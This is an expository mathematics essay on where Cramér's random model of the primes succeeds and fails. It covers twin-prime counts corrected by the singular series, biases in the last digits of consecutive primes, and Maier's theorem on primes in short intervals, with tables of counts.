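# Where Cramér's random model of the primes fails, and what that teaches about heuristic explanations

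## Cramér's random model of the primes and what it predicts

The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér introduced his random model of the primes in 1936. It replaces the primes with a random set that includes each whole number n independently with probability 1/log n (log is the natural logarithm throughout). Number theorists use the model to guess answers to questions they cannot settle by proof, such as how far apart two neighbouring primes can be. Many of these guesses agree with all the evidence, but some are wrong, usually because the model's independent choices ignore how divisibility relates numbers to one another. Proposals for heuristic estimators, algorithms that would return a best guess for a quantity and revise it as new arguments come in, rely on the same kind of guessing, so the model's successes and failures are relevant to them too.

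### The density of the primes

Primes thin out slowly. There are 25 up to 100, 168 up to 1,000 and 78,498 up to a million. The prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved independently in 1896, gives the rate. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, then the ratio of π(x) to x/log x tends to 1 as x grows. In *Small gaps between prime numbers*, the number theorist Soundararajan restates this as a probability. An integer picked at random near x has about a 1 in log x chance of being prime, which is about one in 14 near a million and one in 230 near 10^100.

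The formula x/log x is about 8% too low at a million because it applies the density at x to the whole range below x. Adding up the density as it changes gives the logarithmic integral li(x), the integral of 1/log t up to x, which is much more accurate. At a million, li(x) is too large by 130. There are 24,739,954,287,740,860 primes up to 10^18, and li(x) overshoots by 21,949,555, less than one part in a billion.

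Carl Friedrich Gauss had guessed the density 1/log x from tables long before anyone could prove it. Soundararajan's *The distribution of prime numbers* describes how Gauss divided the numbers up to three million into blocks of a hundred and counted how many blocks held no primes, how many held one, and so on. The density alone cannot predict these counts, because it gives the average number of primes in a block but not the spread around that average.

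### The definition, and what independence adds

For each integer n ≥ 3, let X(n) equal 1 with probability 1/log n and 0 otherwise, with all the X(n) independent. The model's random set is the set of n with X(n) = 1. It starts at 3 because 1/log 2 is about 1.44, which is too large to be a probability. InScight's *Patterns In Primes Via Probability* describes the model as a row of urns, one for each integer, containing red and blue balls. One ball is drawn from each urn, and the positions of the red balls drawn represent the primes.

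Independence is a much stronger assumption than the density. Suppose the number line were cut into blocks of a thousand integers, and each block were either included whole, with probability 1/log n, or left out. The expected count up to x would be practically the same as in Cramér's model, but the set would consist of runs of a thousand consecutive integers separated by long gaps. Independence rules out this construction because it fixes the probability of every combination. The probability that n and n + 2 both belong to the set is 1/log n times 1/log(n + 2), and the probability that a stretch of k numbers is empty is a product of k factors. Every other statistic of the random set can be calculated from the density and independence.

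The model's assumption of independence is a default, not something derived from a property of the primes. Under this presumption of independence, if we know how likely two events are and know of no link between them, we estimate the chance of both by multiplying the two chances, and correct the estimate if we find a link. Some links between primes are obvious. One of n and n + 1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes, whereas the random set almost surely contains infinitely many neighbouring pairs. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, adds that about half of the random "primes" are even. Number theorists always knew about these failures, but Pintz reports that before 1985 they generally believed the model was wrong only in such local matters and was right about the large-scale distribution of the primes.

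The primes are a fixed set, so probabilities don't apply to them directly. Instead, mathematicians prove that a property holds in the model with probability one, then conjecture that the primes have it too. The usual tool is the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which concerns an infinite sequence of events. With probability one, only finitely many of the events happen if their probabilities have a finite sum, and infinitely many happen if the sum is infinite and the events are independent.

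### The count up to x

In Cramér's model, the random set has about li(x) elements below x on average. The choice of whether to include n has variance at most 1/log n. Because the choices are independent, their variances add, giving a total of about x/log x. A typical deviation is the square root of this total, about 155 million at x = 10^18.

A prediction for all large x at once requires a bound on unusually large deviations, which Hoeffding's inequality provides. For a sum of x independent terms between 0 and 1, the probability of differing from the mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2t²/x). Setting t = x^(1/2+ε), for some small fixed ε > 0, makes this bound 2·exp(−2x^(2ε)), which has a finite sum over all x. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the deviation then exceeds x^(1/2+ε) only finitely often, with probability 1. This gives the first prediction, as stated in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic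 models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019), that the count up to x differs from li(x) by at most about the square root of x. At x = 10^18, li(x) exceeds the actual count of primes by 22 million, which is well within that limit.

### Primes in short intervals

The second prediction concerns intervals that start at x and have length (log x)^λ. On average, the model puts μ = (log x)^(λ−1) elements into such an interval. The prediction is that for every λ above 2, the ratio of the actual number to μ tends to 1 as x grows, for all such intervals and not just for most.

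The Chernoff bound shows where the 2 comes from. For a sum of independent variables with values 0 or 1 and mean μ, and for δ between 0 and 1,

P(the count misses μ by more than δμ) ≤ 2·exp(−δ²μ/3).

There is one interval for every starting point x, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma requires these chances to have a finite sum over x. The sum of 1/x is infinite and the sum of 1/x² is finite, so the chances must shrink faster than 1/x, which equals exp(−log x). If λ is above 2, then μ outgrows every multiple of log x, the bound eventually falls below 1/x², and only finitely many intervals have counts that differ from μ by more than the proportion δ. This holds for every positive δ, so the prediction follows.

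At λ = 2 both the argument and its conclusion fail. Since μ equals log x, the chance of a given proportional error is a fixed power of x. An interval holds at least twice its expected number with a chance of about x^(−0.39), and at most half of it with a chance of about x^(−0.15). There are about x/(log x)² non-overlapping intervals of this length up to x, far more than enough for both to happen repeatedly. For λ below 2, even empty intervals keep turning up. Banks and colleagues give a slightly sharper threshold, saying that the conclusion holds whenever the length divided by (log x)² tends to infinity.

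These predictions are asymptotic. With λ = 3 and an error of 10%, the Chernoff bound falls below 1/x only when log x exceeds about 300, so x has more than 130 digits. No complete table of primes extends to numbers nearly that large.

### The largest gap

Cramér introduced the model to study long gaps between primes. The probability that the k numbers after n are all missing from the random set is about (1 − 1/log n)^k, which is close to exp(−k/log n). When k = c(log n)², this is n^(−c). Ford (2020) gives the whole proof in these few lines in *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, etc*. Summing over n up to x, we expect about x^(1−c) gaps of length c(log x)², up to a factor of about log x, because a long gap contains many possible starting points but should be counted only once.

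If c is below 1, that number grows with x; at x = 10^18 and c = 1/2, it is roughly ten million gaps of length 859 or more. If c is above 1, it tends to zero, and the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the entire set almost surely has only finitely many such gaps. So the third prediction is that the largest gap up to x is about (log x)². Cramér proved a version of this for the random set and remarked that for the primes "some similar relation may hold".

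Tables of record prime gaps agree fairly well with the model. According to Banks and colleagues, the ratio of the largest gap to (log x)² up to 10^18 peaks at about 0.92, with the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. Proven bounds are much weaker. Even assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Cramér could show only that gaps are at most of order √x·log x, which is tens of billions at 10^18, where the model gives about 1,700.

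### Why number theorists trusted the model

The first prediction, applied to the primes, amounts to the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s exceeds 1, and it has a natural extension to all other complex numbers except s = 1. It vanishes at the negative even integers, which are called its trivial zeros. The remaining zeros all have real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that their real part is always 1/2.

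An exact formula of Riemann's links these zeros to the primes. If we count each prime p and each of its powers with weight log p, the total up to x is x minus the sum of x^ρ/ρ over the nontrivial zeros ρ, apart from negligible terms. A zero with real part β therefore adds to the total a wave whose height grows like x^β. If every β is 1/2, the sum of the waves stays below x^(1/2+ε). If some β is larger, the error is sometimes larger too. So the primes satisfy prediction (1) if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

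Cramér's model is built on random draws, and its prediction of the Riemann hypothesis was good reason to take it seriously. But that prediction is weaker evidence for independence than it seems. The count for the set made of solid blocks of a thousand integers also stays within x^(1/2+ε) of li(x), because the blocks multiply the typical error by about 32 without changing the power of x. Counts in short intervals are a stricter test of independence.

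Atle Selberg gave support for this prediction too. In 1943 he proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that an interval of length h after x contains about h/log x primes for almost all x, provided that h/(log x)² tends to infinity. "Almost all" means that the exceptions make up a vanishing proportion of the starting points. Selberg weighted each prime p by log p, so that the expected total in the interval is h, and bounded the variance, the average squared error over x between X and 2X, by a constant times h(log X)². By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of x at which the error exceeds δh is then at most a constant times (log X)²/(δ²h), which tends to 0 under exactly Selberg's condition on h.

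The exponent in Selberg's condition matches the one in the model's threshold partly by coincidence, and the match makes the model look better. Selberg needed (log x)² because his bound on the variance was too weak for anything shorter. In the model, that length is needed only to rule out all exceptions beyond some point; for almost all intervals, any length that grows faster than log x is enough. Soundararajan notes that a sharper formula for the variance, which most experts believe, would give Selberg's result for almost all intervals from length (log x)^(1+δ) on.

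Much less was known about what holds for every interval. Guido Hoheisel showed that intervals of length x^θ contain the expected number of primes for θ = 1 − 1/33000, and Martin Huxley later proved this for every θ above 7/12. The Riemann hypothesis would extend it to every θ above 1/2. Nobody could check the model in the enormous range of lengths between a power of log x and x^(1/2), and the results they could prove for similar lengths agreed with it. The second prediction was widely believed until 1985, when Helmut Maier proved that for every λ there are exceptions at arbitrarily large x.

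### Three standings of a failure

Maier's theorem is about the primes themselves and relies on no unproved assumptions, so the failure it shows in Cramér's model is proved. The model's trivial failure with neighbouring numbers is also proved.

Other failures are *conditional on a named conjecture*. The model predicts about x/(log x)² pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) up to x. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, which takes divisibility into account, predicts about 1.32 times as many. Hardly anyone doubts the larger figure, but, as Pintz remarks, no one can yet disprove the smaller one.

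A failure may also be *predicted only by a better model*. Random models that account for small divisors predict a largest gap of at least about 1.12(log x)², whereas Cramér's model predicts (log x)². This is a fairly good reason to doubt the constant in Cramér's prediction, but it is still an inference from a random set to the primes, and the record gaps found so far do not support it.

The model also makes a finer prediction about the count up to x than the one above, and this prediction is provably wrong whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. With each prime p weighted by log p, the typical error should be about √(x·log x). Cramér showed in 1920 that under the Riemann hypothesis the error is on average no larger than about √x. If the hypothesis is false, the error is infinitely often larger than the model allows. Pintz gives both parts of this argument. Because the hypothesis is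 unsettled, nobody can yet prove in which direction the prediction is wrong.

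## Wrong counts for pairs and patterns of primes, and the correction for small divisors

The plainest error in Cramér's model concerns consecutive integers. The only consecutive integers that are both prime are 2 and 3, but the model's random set has roughly 6,200 such pairs below a million. With probability 1 it has infinitely many, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, because the pairs 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and so on are chosen independently and their probabilities have an infinite sum. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, counts this among the model's "local limitations" and remarks that Cramér never meant the model literally.

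The error comes from treating even and odd numbers alike. An even number above 2 has no chance of being prime, so an odd number near n must have a chance of 2/log n to keep the overall density at 1/log n. Using these two probabilities leaves the expected count of primes up to x almost unchanged and removes the impossible pairs.

### Twin primes

The same change doubles the predicted frequency of twin primes. A random n is odd half the time, and if it is, n and n + 2 are both prime with probability (2/log n)². The chance of a twin pair is therefore half of 4/(log n)², or 2/(log n)², compared with 1/(log n)² in Cramér's model.

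Other primes need a correction too. If 3 divides neither n nor n + 2, then n must leave remainder 2 on division by 3, which has a chance of 1/3. For two unrelated numbers, the chance that 3 divides neither is (2/3)², or 4/9. The ratio of the two is 3/4, so divisibility by 3 makes twin primes rarer than independence suggests. For any odd prime p, n has to avoid two of the p possible remainders, and the correction factor is

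(1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

| Prime p | Chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2 | Same chance for two unrelated numbers | Correction factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.4063 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.3672 |
| 11 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 99/100 | 1.3535 |
| 13 | 11/13 | 144/169 | 143/144 | 1.3441 |

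The factors approach 1 quickly, and their product over all primes converges to about 1.3203. Multiplying them also assumes independence, but this assumption is much safer. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders of a random number on division by different primes are independent, as long as the product of those primes is small compared with the range of numbers. For larger primes, independence is again only an assumption.

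Multiplying the chances in the second column, without taking ratios, gives the wrong density of primes. A number n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it, but the product of 1 − 1/p over those primes is about 1.123/log n, by a theorem of Franz Mertens. The true density near n is about 1/log n, so the product is 12% too large. Banks and colleagues recount that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, who knew of this problem in 1923, pointed out that one could just as well take the product over all primes below n, which would halve the answer. Hardy and Littlewood concluded that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics." The ratios avoid the problem because the same error appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The prime number theorem supplies the density, and the small primes are needed only for the link between n and n + 2.

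The corrected prediction for the number of twin prime pairs up to x is 1.3203 times the integral of 1/(log t)² from 2 to x. PrimePages' *Twin Primes* lists the predicted values next to the actual counts. Dividing a predicted value by 1.3203 gives the prediction of Cramér's model.

| x | Twin prime pairs up to x | Corrected prediction | Cramér's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 8,169 | 8,248 | 6,247 |
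| 10^8 | 440,312 | 440,368 | 333,530 |
| 10^10 | 27,412,679 | 27,411,417 | 20,761,135 |

Cramér's model predicts 6.65 million too few twin prime pairs up to 10^10, about 24% of the actual count. The model's random fluctuations would be only around 4,600 pairs. The prediction corrected for small divisors is off by 1,262. *Twin Prime Statistics* (Dubner, 2005) reports that the corrected formula gives excellent results up to about 10^16 and presents statistics that support it up to 10^600.

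This failure still depends on a conjecture, because number theorists have proved only an upper bound. Selberg's sieve, a method for bounding how many numbers have no small prime factors, shows that there are at most about eight times as many twin primes up to x as the corrected formula predicts. No one has proved a lower bound that grows with x, so there could still be only finitely many twin primes.

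Twin primes don't behave like independent draws even with the corrected probabilities. Brent divided the numbers up to ten million into 1,000 blocks and compared the number of twin primes in each block with the corrected expectation. The counts matched the expectation so closely that independent draws would match it as well or better with a probability of only about 4.5 × 10^−18. For ten million numbers starting at 10^9 the probability was 3.7%, which is unremarkable, but starting at 10^10 it was about one in 8,000. So the correction gives the right number of twin primes, but the counts per block sometimes vary less than independence would predict.

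### The singular series and the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture

The same method works for any prime pattern, a fixed set H of k shifts for which one counts the n that make every n + h prime. Twin primes are the pattern {0, 2}. For each prime p, let ν(p) be the number of different remainders that the shifts leave on division by p. If p is to divide none of the numbers n + h, then n has to avoid ν(p) remainders, so the chance is 1 − ν(p)/p. Independence would give (1 − 1/p)^k. The product of the ratios over all primes,

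S(H) = ∏ (1 − ν(p)/p)/(1 − 1/p)^k,

is the singular series of the pattern. It converges because once p is larger than every shift, ν(p) equals k and the factor differs from 1 by only about k(k − 1)/(2p²).

The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, published in 1923, states that the number of n up to x that fit the pattern is asymptotically S(H) times the integral of 1/(log t)^k from 2 to x. Cramér's model predicts the integral without the factor S(H). For k = 1 the conjecture is the prime number theorem, but nobody has proved any case with k ≥ 2 and S(H) nonzero.

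The product is called a "series" because Hardy and Littlewood found it as one. Their circle method turns the count into an integral around a circle and estimates the contributions near fractions with small denominators. Adding these contributions gives an infinite series, which equals the product above. Pintz notes that the two derivations rest on completely different bases. Their agreement is some evidence that the correction isn't an artefact of one way of guessing.

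The singular series is zero when the shifts leave every possible remainder on division by some prime. One of the numbers n + h is then always a multiple of that prime. Only primes up to k need checking, since k shifts cannot leave more than k remainders. For example, the shifts {0, 2, 4} leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3, and the only prime triple of this form is 3, 5, 7. Cramér's model predicts about 500 such triples below a million and infinitely many in all. This failure of the model is proved, like the one for consecutive integers.

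Changing the last shift to 6 makes Cramér's model undercount instead of overcount. The shifts 0, 2 and 6 are all even, so the factor at p = 2 is (1/2)/(1/8) = 4. Divided by 3, they leave only the remainders 0 and 2, so the factor at 3 is (1/3)/(8/27) = 9/8. For every larger prime the three remainders differ and the factor is (1 − 3/p)/(1 − 1/p)³, which is 0.781 at p = 5, 0.907 at p = 7 and 0.968 at p = 11. The full product is about 2.858. If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is true, the model predicts only about a third of the actual number of primes p for which p + 2 and p + 6 are also prime.

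The number of prime pairs a distance d apart also depends heavily on the small divisors of d. If an odd prime p divides d, then n and n + d leave the same remainder on division by p, so n has to avoid one remainder instead of two. Each such p multiplies the singular series by (p − 1)/(p − 2) compared with twin primes. Pairs of primes 6 apart should therefore be twice as common as twin primes, and pairs 30 apart 2.67 times as common, whereas Cramér's model predicts nearly the same number at every distance. Soundararajan points out that the conjecture also implies that every even number occurs infinitely often as the gap between one prime and the next. Nobody has proved this for any particular even number.

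In a stronger version of the conjecture, the error is at most about √x. For a single shift, this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Banks and colleagues report extensive numerical evidence for an error this small in a few cases, including {0, 2}, {0, 2, 6} and {0, 4, 6}, though most of that work appears only on web pages.

### Why the model still gets ordinary gaps right

Cramér's model in effect assumes that every singular series equals 1. In 1976 Patrick Gallagher showed that this is correct on average. The average of the singular series over all patterns of k different shifts between 1 and h tends to 1 as h grows.

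For pairs, the singular series is zero at odd distances and averages 2 at even ones. The imbalance is greater for triples. A triple can occur infinitely often among the primes only if its three shifts are all even or all odd, which has probability 1/4, and do not leave all three remainders on division by 3, which has probability 7/9. About 19% of triples meet both conditions, and their singular series average about 5.1.

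The errors balance because the correction factor at each prime p averages exactly 1 over random shifts. Suppose the k shifts leave independent random remainders on division by p. For a given n, each n + h is a multiple of p with chance 1/p, so the chance that none of them is a multiple of p is exactly (1 − 1/p)^k, the value Cramér's model assumes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the product of the correction factors over any finite set of primes also averages exactly 1. A full proof also has to deal with large primes and with the requirement that the shifts be different.

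Gallagher used this average to find how primes are distributed in intervals of length λ·log x, where λ is a fixed positive number. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts how often each pattern occurs. Adding these predictions over all patterns of k shifts in the interval gives the expected number of ways to choose k primes from it. Since the singular series averages 1, the sum tends to λ^k/k!, the same as in Cramér's model. Knowing this number for every k determines the whole distribution, which is a Poisson distribution, the usual law for independent rare events:

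P(the interval contains exactly k primes) → e^(−λ)·λ^k/k!.

With λ = 1, about 37% of intervals should have no primes, 37% should have one and 18% should have two. The gap after a prime p should also exceed λ·log p with probability e^(−λ), so about 13.5% of gaps should be more than twice the average. For the primes, this depends on the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture and holds only for fixed λ, since the Poisson law breaks down for the longest gaps.

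The model predicts gaps correctly only at this coarse scale. It allows odd gaps and does not predict the excess of gaps that are multiples of 6. Near 10^18 the average gap is about 41, so a range such as "between one and two times the average" includes about forty different gap lengths, and most of the errors for particular lengths cancel.

Some weaker consequences of the Poisson law have been proved without assuming any conjecture. The law implies that some gaps between primes are arbitrarily small compared with the average gap. Dan Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım proved this in 2005, and Soundararajan shows that their proof relies on Gallagher's average. Mastrostefano later proved, in a theorem cited by Banks and colleagues, that for every whole number m, if λ is small enough, a positive proportion of the intervals from n to n + λ·log n contain exactly m primes. Proving that these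 proportions match the Poisson law seems very far off, even for a single λ.

### The last digits of consecutive primes

Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run each ending is equally common. If a prime's last digit had no bearing on the next prime's, all 16 pairs of last digits would be equally common too, and each would occur about 6.25 million times among the first hundred million primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016) counted the pairs in that range in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*.

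| Last digit of the prime | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

The last digit repeats in 18.1% of cases instead of 25%. Random fluctuations would change these counts by only a few thousand. The effect is far larger than Chebyshev's bias, the slight excess of primes with certain remainders, and follows a different pattern. Chebyshev's bias favours the endings 3 and 7, yet 3–3 and 7–7 are rarer than 1–1 and 9–9.

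Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover Prime Conspiracy* (2016) describes the first explanation that the two mathematicians considered. After 43, numbers with each of the other possible endings (47, 49 and 51) come before the next number ending in 3 (53). This explains part of the bias. If we exclude multiples of 2 and 5 and choose each remaining number independently, with the roughly 12% chance that applies in this range, the last digit repeats about 20% of the time. That accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop from 25% to 18.1%.

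But the explanation implies that a prime ending in 3 should most often be followed by one ending in 7, when 9 is more common. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture suggests why. The shortest distance from a 3 to a 7 is 4 and from a 3 to a 9 is 6, and pairs of primes 6 apart are twice as common as pairs 4 apart. The explanation also accounts for less of the bias among larger primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan note that the number of primes up to x followed by another within ten is at most of order x/(log x)², whereas the bias they predict is larger by a factor of log log x.

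Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan base their own explanation on the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. If n is a prime with a given last digit, then n + h is the next prime exactly when n + h is prime and all the numbers in between are composite. They wrote the indicator of each number's primality (1 if prime, 0 if not) as its expected value plus a deviation, and multiplied everything out. The conjecture predicts the average of each product of deviations. They kept only the products of two deviations, because earlier work by Hugh Montgomery and Soundararajan suggests that products of more than two nearly cancel when summed over many patterns. They then added up the results over all distances h that give the next prime a particular last digit.

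The bias comes from a small shortfall in Gallagher's average. Over the distances from 1 to 30, the singular series for pairs averages about 0.965. The argument about random remainders roughly explains why. It gives an average of exactly 1, but it allows the two shifts to be equal. Every prime divides the distance 0, so that distance would have a very large correction factor, and leaving it out lowers the average over the rest. The total shortfall up to distance h grows like half the logarithm of h. Zero is a multiple of 10, and when the distances are sorted by their last digit, the growing part of the shortfall falls entirely on the multiples of 10, which are the distances between primes with the same last digit.

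Gaps between consecutive primes are typically about log x long, so the shortfall is of order log log x. For last digits, the conjecture of Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan is that the number of consecutive pairs up to x is

(li(x)/16)·(1 − (3/2)·log log x/log x + c/log x + …) if the digits are the same, and

(li(x)/16)·(1 + (1/2)·log log x/log x + c/log x + …) if they differ.

The constant c is about −0.34 for all four repeated-digit pairs. It varies among the other pairs, which accounts for most of the differences in their counts. Under the formula, reversing a pair and replacing each digit d by 10 − d should leave the count nearly unchanged. In the table, the counts for 1–3 and 7–9 differ by only 2,432.

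All 16 combinations become equally common in the limit, but log log x/log x shrinks very slowly. From the terms above, the last digit should repeat in 19.1% of cases up to 10^9, 20.2% up to 10^12, 21.4% up to 10^18 and 24.1% up to 10^100. The actual figures are 17.9% up to 10^9 and 19.5% up to 10^12. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan attribute the difference to further terms that also shrink slowly. The integral they derived the formula from is more exact and gives 19.8% up to 10^12.

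One of their predictions looks wrong over a long range of x. The formula implies that 1–3 should be more common than 1–7, but 1–7 is ahead in the table and for every x from 41,231 to about 5.076 × 10^11. At about 5.082 × 10^11, 1–3 takes the lead and appears to keep it. A test on the first ten billion primes would therefore have seemed to be evidence against the formula.

A prime's last digit depends on more than the last digit of the prime before it. If the digits formed a Markov chain, where each depends only on the one before, the table would determine how often a digit returns after two steps. For a prime ending in 1, this would be 25.2% of the time. The conjecture predicts about 23% in this range, because the bias against repetition persists at the second step, though it is weaker there, of order 1/log x rather than (log log x)/log x.

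A proof of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture would not automatically prove the formula for last digits, because the derivation involves applying the conjecture to patterns whose size grows with x, ignoring the error terms and discarding the larger patterns without proof. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan expect that a similar bias can be proved for numbers free of small prime factors. For the primes, the proved results cover the combinations that the formula predicts are rarest, those in which the last digit repeats. Daniel Shiu proved that each repeated digit occurs infinitely often, and James Maynard proved that each occurs for a positive proportion of primes. According to Lamb (2016), nobody can prove even that the other combinations, which should be more common, occur infinitely often.

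No one worked out this consequence until 93 years after Hardy and Littlewood published their correction, although several people came close. In a paper published in 1977, Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán guessed that the possible pairs of remainders when consecutive primes are divided by 4 aren't equally common. They also suggested that one repeated pair makes up a vanishing proportion of the total, which Maynard's theorem rules out. In 2002 Chung-Ming Ko published counts that showed the bias. In 2011 Avner Ash and three colleagues used the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture to write the frequency of each pair as a large sum of singular series, but they couldn't tell from the sum whether the frequencies would even out.

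## Maier's theorem on primes in short intervals

In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the number of primes in short intervals varies more than Cramér's model allows. For a fixed λ above 1, the expected number of primes between x and x + (log x)^λ is about (log x)^(λ−1). Maier showed that for each such λ there is a constant δ > 0 such that, at arbitrarily large x, some of these intervals contain at least 1 + δ times the expected number of primes and others contain at most 1 − δ times that number.

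This contradicts Cramér's model for every λ above 2, since the model predicts that the ratio tends to 1. Even when λ is 100, and the model's random fluctuations are negligible compared with the expected (log x)^99 primes, the ratio differs from 1 by at least a fixed amount for arbitrarily large x.

The cause is divisibility by small primes, as it was for twin primes. In most long intervals the corrections for small primes nearly cancel, as one would expect from Gallagher's result that they cancel on average over many patterns. The exceptions that Maier found begin just after a number that is divisible by all the small primes.

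### Quasi-primes just above zero

A quasi-prime is an integer with no prime factor up to a chosen bound z. Every prime above z is a quasi-prime, so an interval with unusually few quasi-primes is likely to have unusually few primes.

Let P be the product of all primes up to z. Whether n is a quasi-prime depends only on the remainder when n is divided by P, so the pattern of quasi-primes repeats with period P. In each period, the proportion of quasi-primes is exactly the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes p up to z. By Mertens' theorem, this is about e^(−γ)/log z, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant and e^(−γ) ≈ 0.561.

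But P is roughly e^z, and a much shorter interval need not contain the average number of quasi-primes for its length. Soundararajan gives the standard bound, which is that the number of quasi-primes up to y differs from the average by at most about the number of divisors of P. For z = 100, P is the product of 25 primes and has 2^25 divisors, about 34 million, so the bound is useless for an interval of length 10,000.

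We can count the quasi-primes up to z² directly. Every composite number in this range has a prime factor no larger than z, so the only quasi-primes are 1 and the primes between z and z². By the prime number theorem, there are about z²/log(z²) of them, which is 0.5·z²/log z. The average density gives 0.561·z²/log z, so the interval from 1 to z² has only about 0.891 times as many quasi-primes as an average interval of that length.

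This is the 12% discrepancy that Hardy and Littlewood knew of, since 1/0.891 is about 1.12. They saw it as a flaw in a heuristic, but Maier used it as a fact about the numbers in a particular interval and then carried that fact over to the primes.

The discrepancy approaches its limit of 10.9% slowly. For z = 1,000, there are 78,331 quasi-primes up to a million, 3% fewer than the average of about 81,000. For z = 10^9 and an interval up to 10^18, the deficit is 8.7%.

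Soundararajan gives an example that shows why independence fails here. He replaces the primes up to z with only those between (log x)^0.9 and (log x)/100, and counts the numbers up to h = (log x)^θ that none of them divides. The sum of 1/p over these primes tends to a = log(10/9), about 0.105. From h numbers we subtract the multiples of each prime, about ah in total, and add back the multiples of two different primes, about a²h/2. If divisibility by different primes were independent, we would then subtract a³h/6 for the multiples of three primes, and so on, giving h times the full series for e^(−a), or 0.9h.

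If θ is between 2 and 2.7, however, any three of these primes have a product larger than h. No number up to h is a multiple of three of them, so the series stops early:

1 − a + a²/2 ≈ 0.90019.

That is slightly more than 0.9. If θ is between 2.7 and 3.6, the term for three primes also counts, and the total drops to about 0.899995, slightly less than 0.9. The excess becomes a deficit because numbers in the longer interval can have one more prime factor.

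### The Buchstab function

In 1937 Alexander Buchstab found the number of quasi-primes in an initial interval of any length that is a fixed power of z. If y = z^u, there are about ω(u)·y/log z quasi-primes up to y, where ω is the Buchstab function. It equals 1/u for u between 1 and 2. For larger u it is continuous and satisfies

(u·ω(u))′ = ω(u − 1).

The value of ω(u) depends on values of ω at smaller arguments because every composite quasi-prime is the product of its smallest prime factor p and a quasi-prime in the shorter interval up to y/p. For u between 2 and 3, the equation gives ω(u) = (1 + log(u − 1))/u. The term 1/u comes from primes, and the term log(u − 1)/u comes from products of two primes above z.

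Dividing by the average density e^(−γ)/log z gives e^γ·ω(u), the ratio of the actual number of quasi-primes up to z^u to the expected number.

| u | Quasi-primes up to z^u, apart from 1 | Actual number divided by expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | primes | 1.187 |
| 2 | primes | 0.891 |
| 2.5 | primes and products of two primes | 1.001 |
| 2.76 | primes and products of two primes | 1.010 |
| 3 | primes and products of two primes | 1.005 |
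| 3.47 | products of at most three primes | 0.999 |

The peak near 2.76 is where (u − 1)·log(u − 1) = 1, and 3.47 is close to the next minimum.

The ratio tends to 1 as u grows, and Jeffrey Lagarias, in the survey *Euler's constant* (2013), gives this convergence a crucial role in Maier's proof. For the theorem, the ratio must also keep crossing 1, since otherwise a sufficiently large λ would have only excesses or only deficits. Vaughan (2023), in *Math 571 Maier's Theorem*, presents Nicolaas de Bruijn's proof that the difference ω(u) − e^(−γ) changes sign in every interval [t − 1, t] with t ≥ 2. De Bruijn constructed a positive function ξ for which

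∫ (ω(u) − e^(−γ))·ξ(u) du + t·(ω(t) − e^(−γ))·ξ(t − 1) = 0,

where the integral runs from t − 1 to t. If the difference were positive throughout the interval, both terms would be positive and could not add up to zero. The same argument excludes a difference that is always negative. Henryk Iwaniec later showed that the difference crosses zero either once or twice in each interval of length 1.

### A toy matrix

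The pattern of quasi-primes repeats with period P, so the interval just above zero has an exact copy just above every multiple of P. Maier lines up many of these copies and counts the primes in all of them together.

The number 210 = 2·3·5·7 gives a small example. Of the numbers from 1 to 210, 48 are coprime to 210 (divisible by none of 2, 3, 5 and 7), so ten consecutive numbers contain 10·48/210 ≈ 2.29 of them on average. The numbers from 1 to 10 contain only one, the number 1, while the numbers from 11 to 20 contain four (11, 13, 17 and 19). Adding a multiple of 210 to every number in either block leaves these counts unchanged.

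| r | Primes from 210r + 1 to 210r + 10 | Primes from 210r + 11 to 210r + 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 223, 227, 229 |
| 2 | 421 | 431, 433, 439 |
| 3 | 631 | 641, 643, 647 |
| 4 | none | 853, 857, 859 |
| 5 | 1051 | 1061, 1063, 1069 |
| 6 | none | 1277, 1279 |
| 7 | 1471 | 1481, 1483, 1487, 1489 |
| 8 | none | 1693, 1697, 1699 |
| 9 | none | 1901, 1907 |
| 10 | none | 2111, 2113 |
| Total | 5 | 28 |

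Cramér's model predicts about 14.7 primes for each set of ten blocks. Multiplying this by the number of coprime positions in each block and dividing by 2.29 gives 6.4 for the first set and 25.7 for the second, much closer to the actual counts of 5 and 28.

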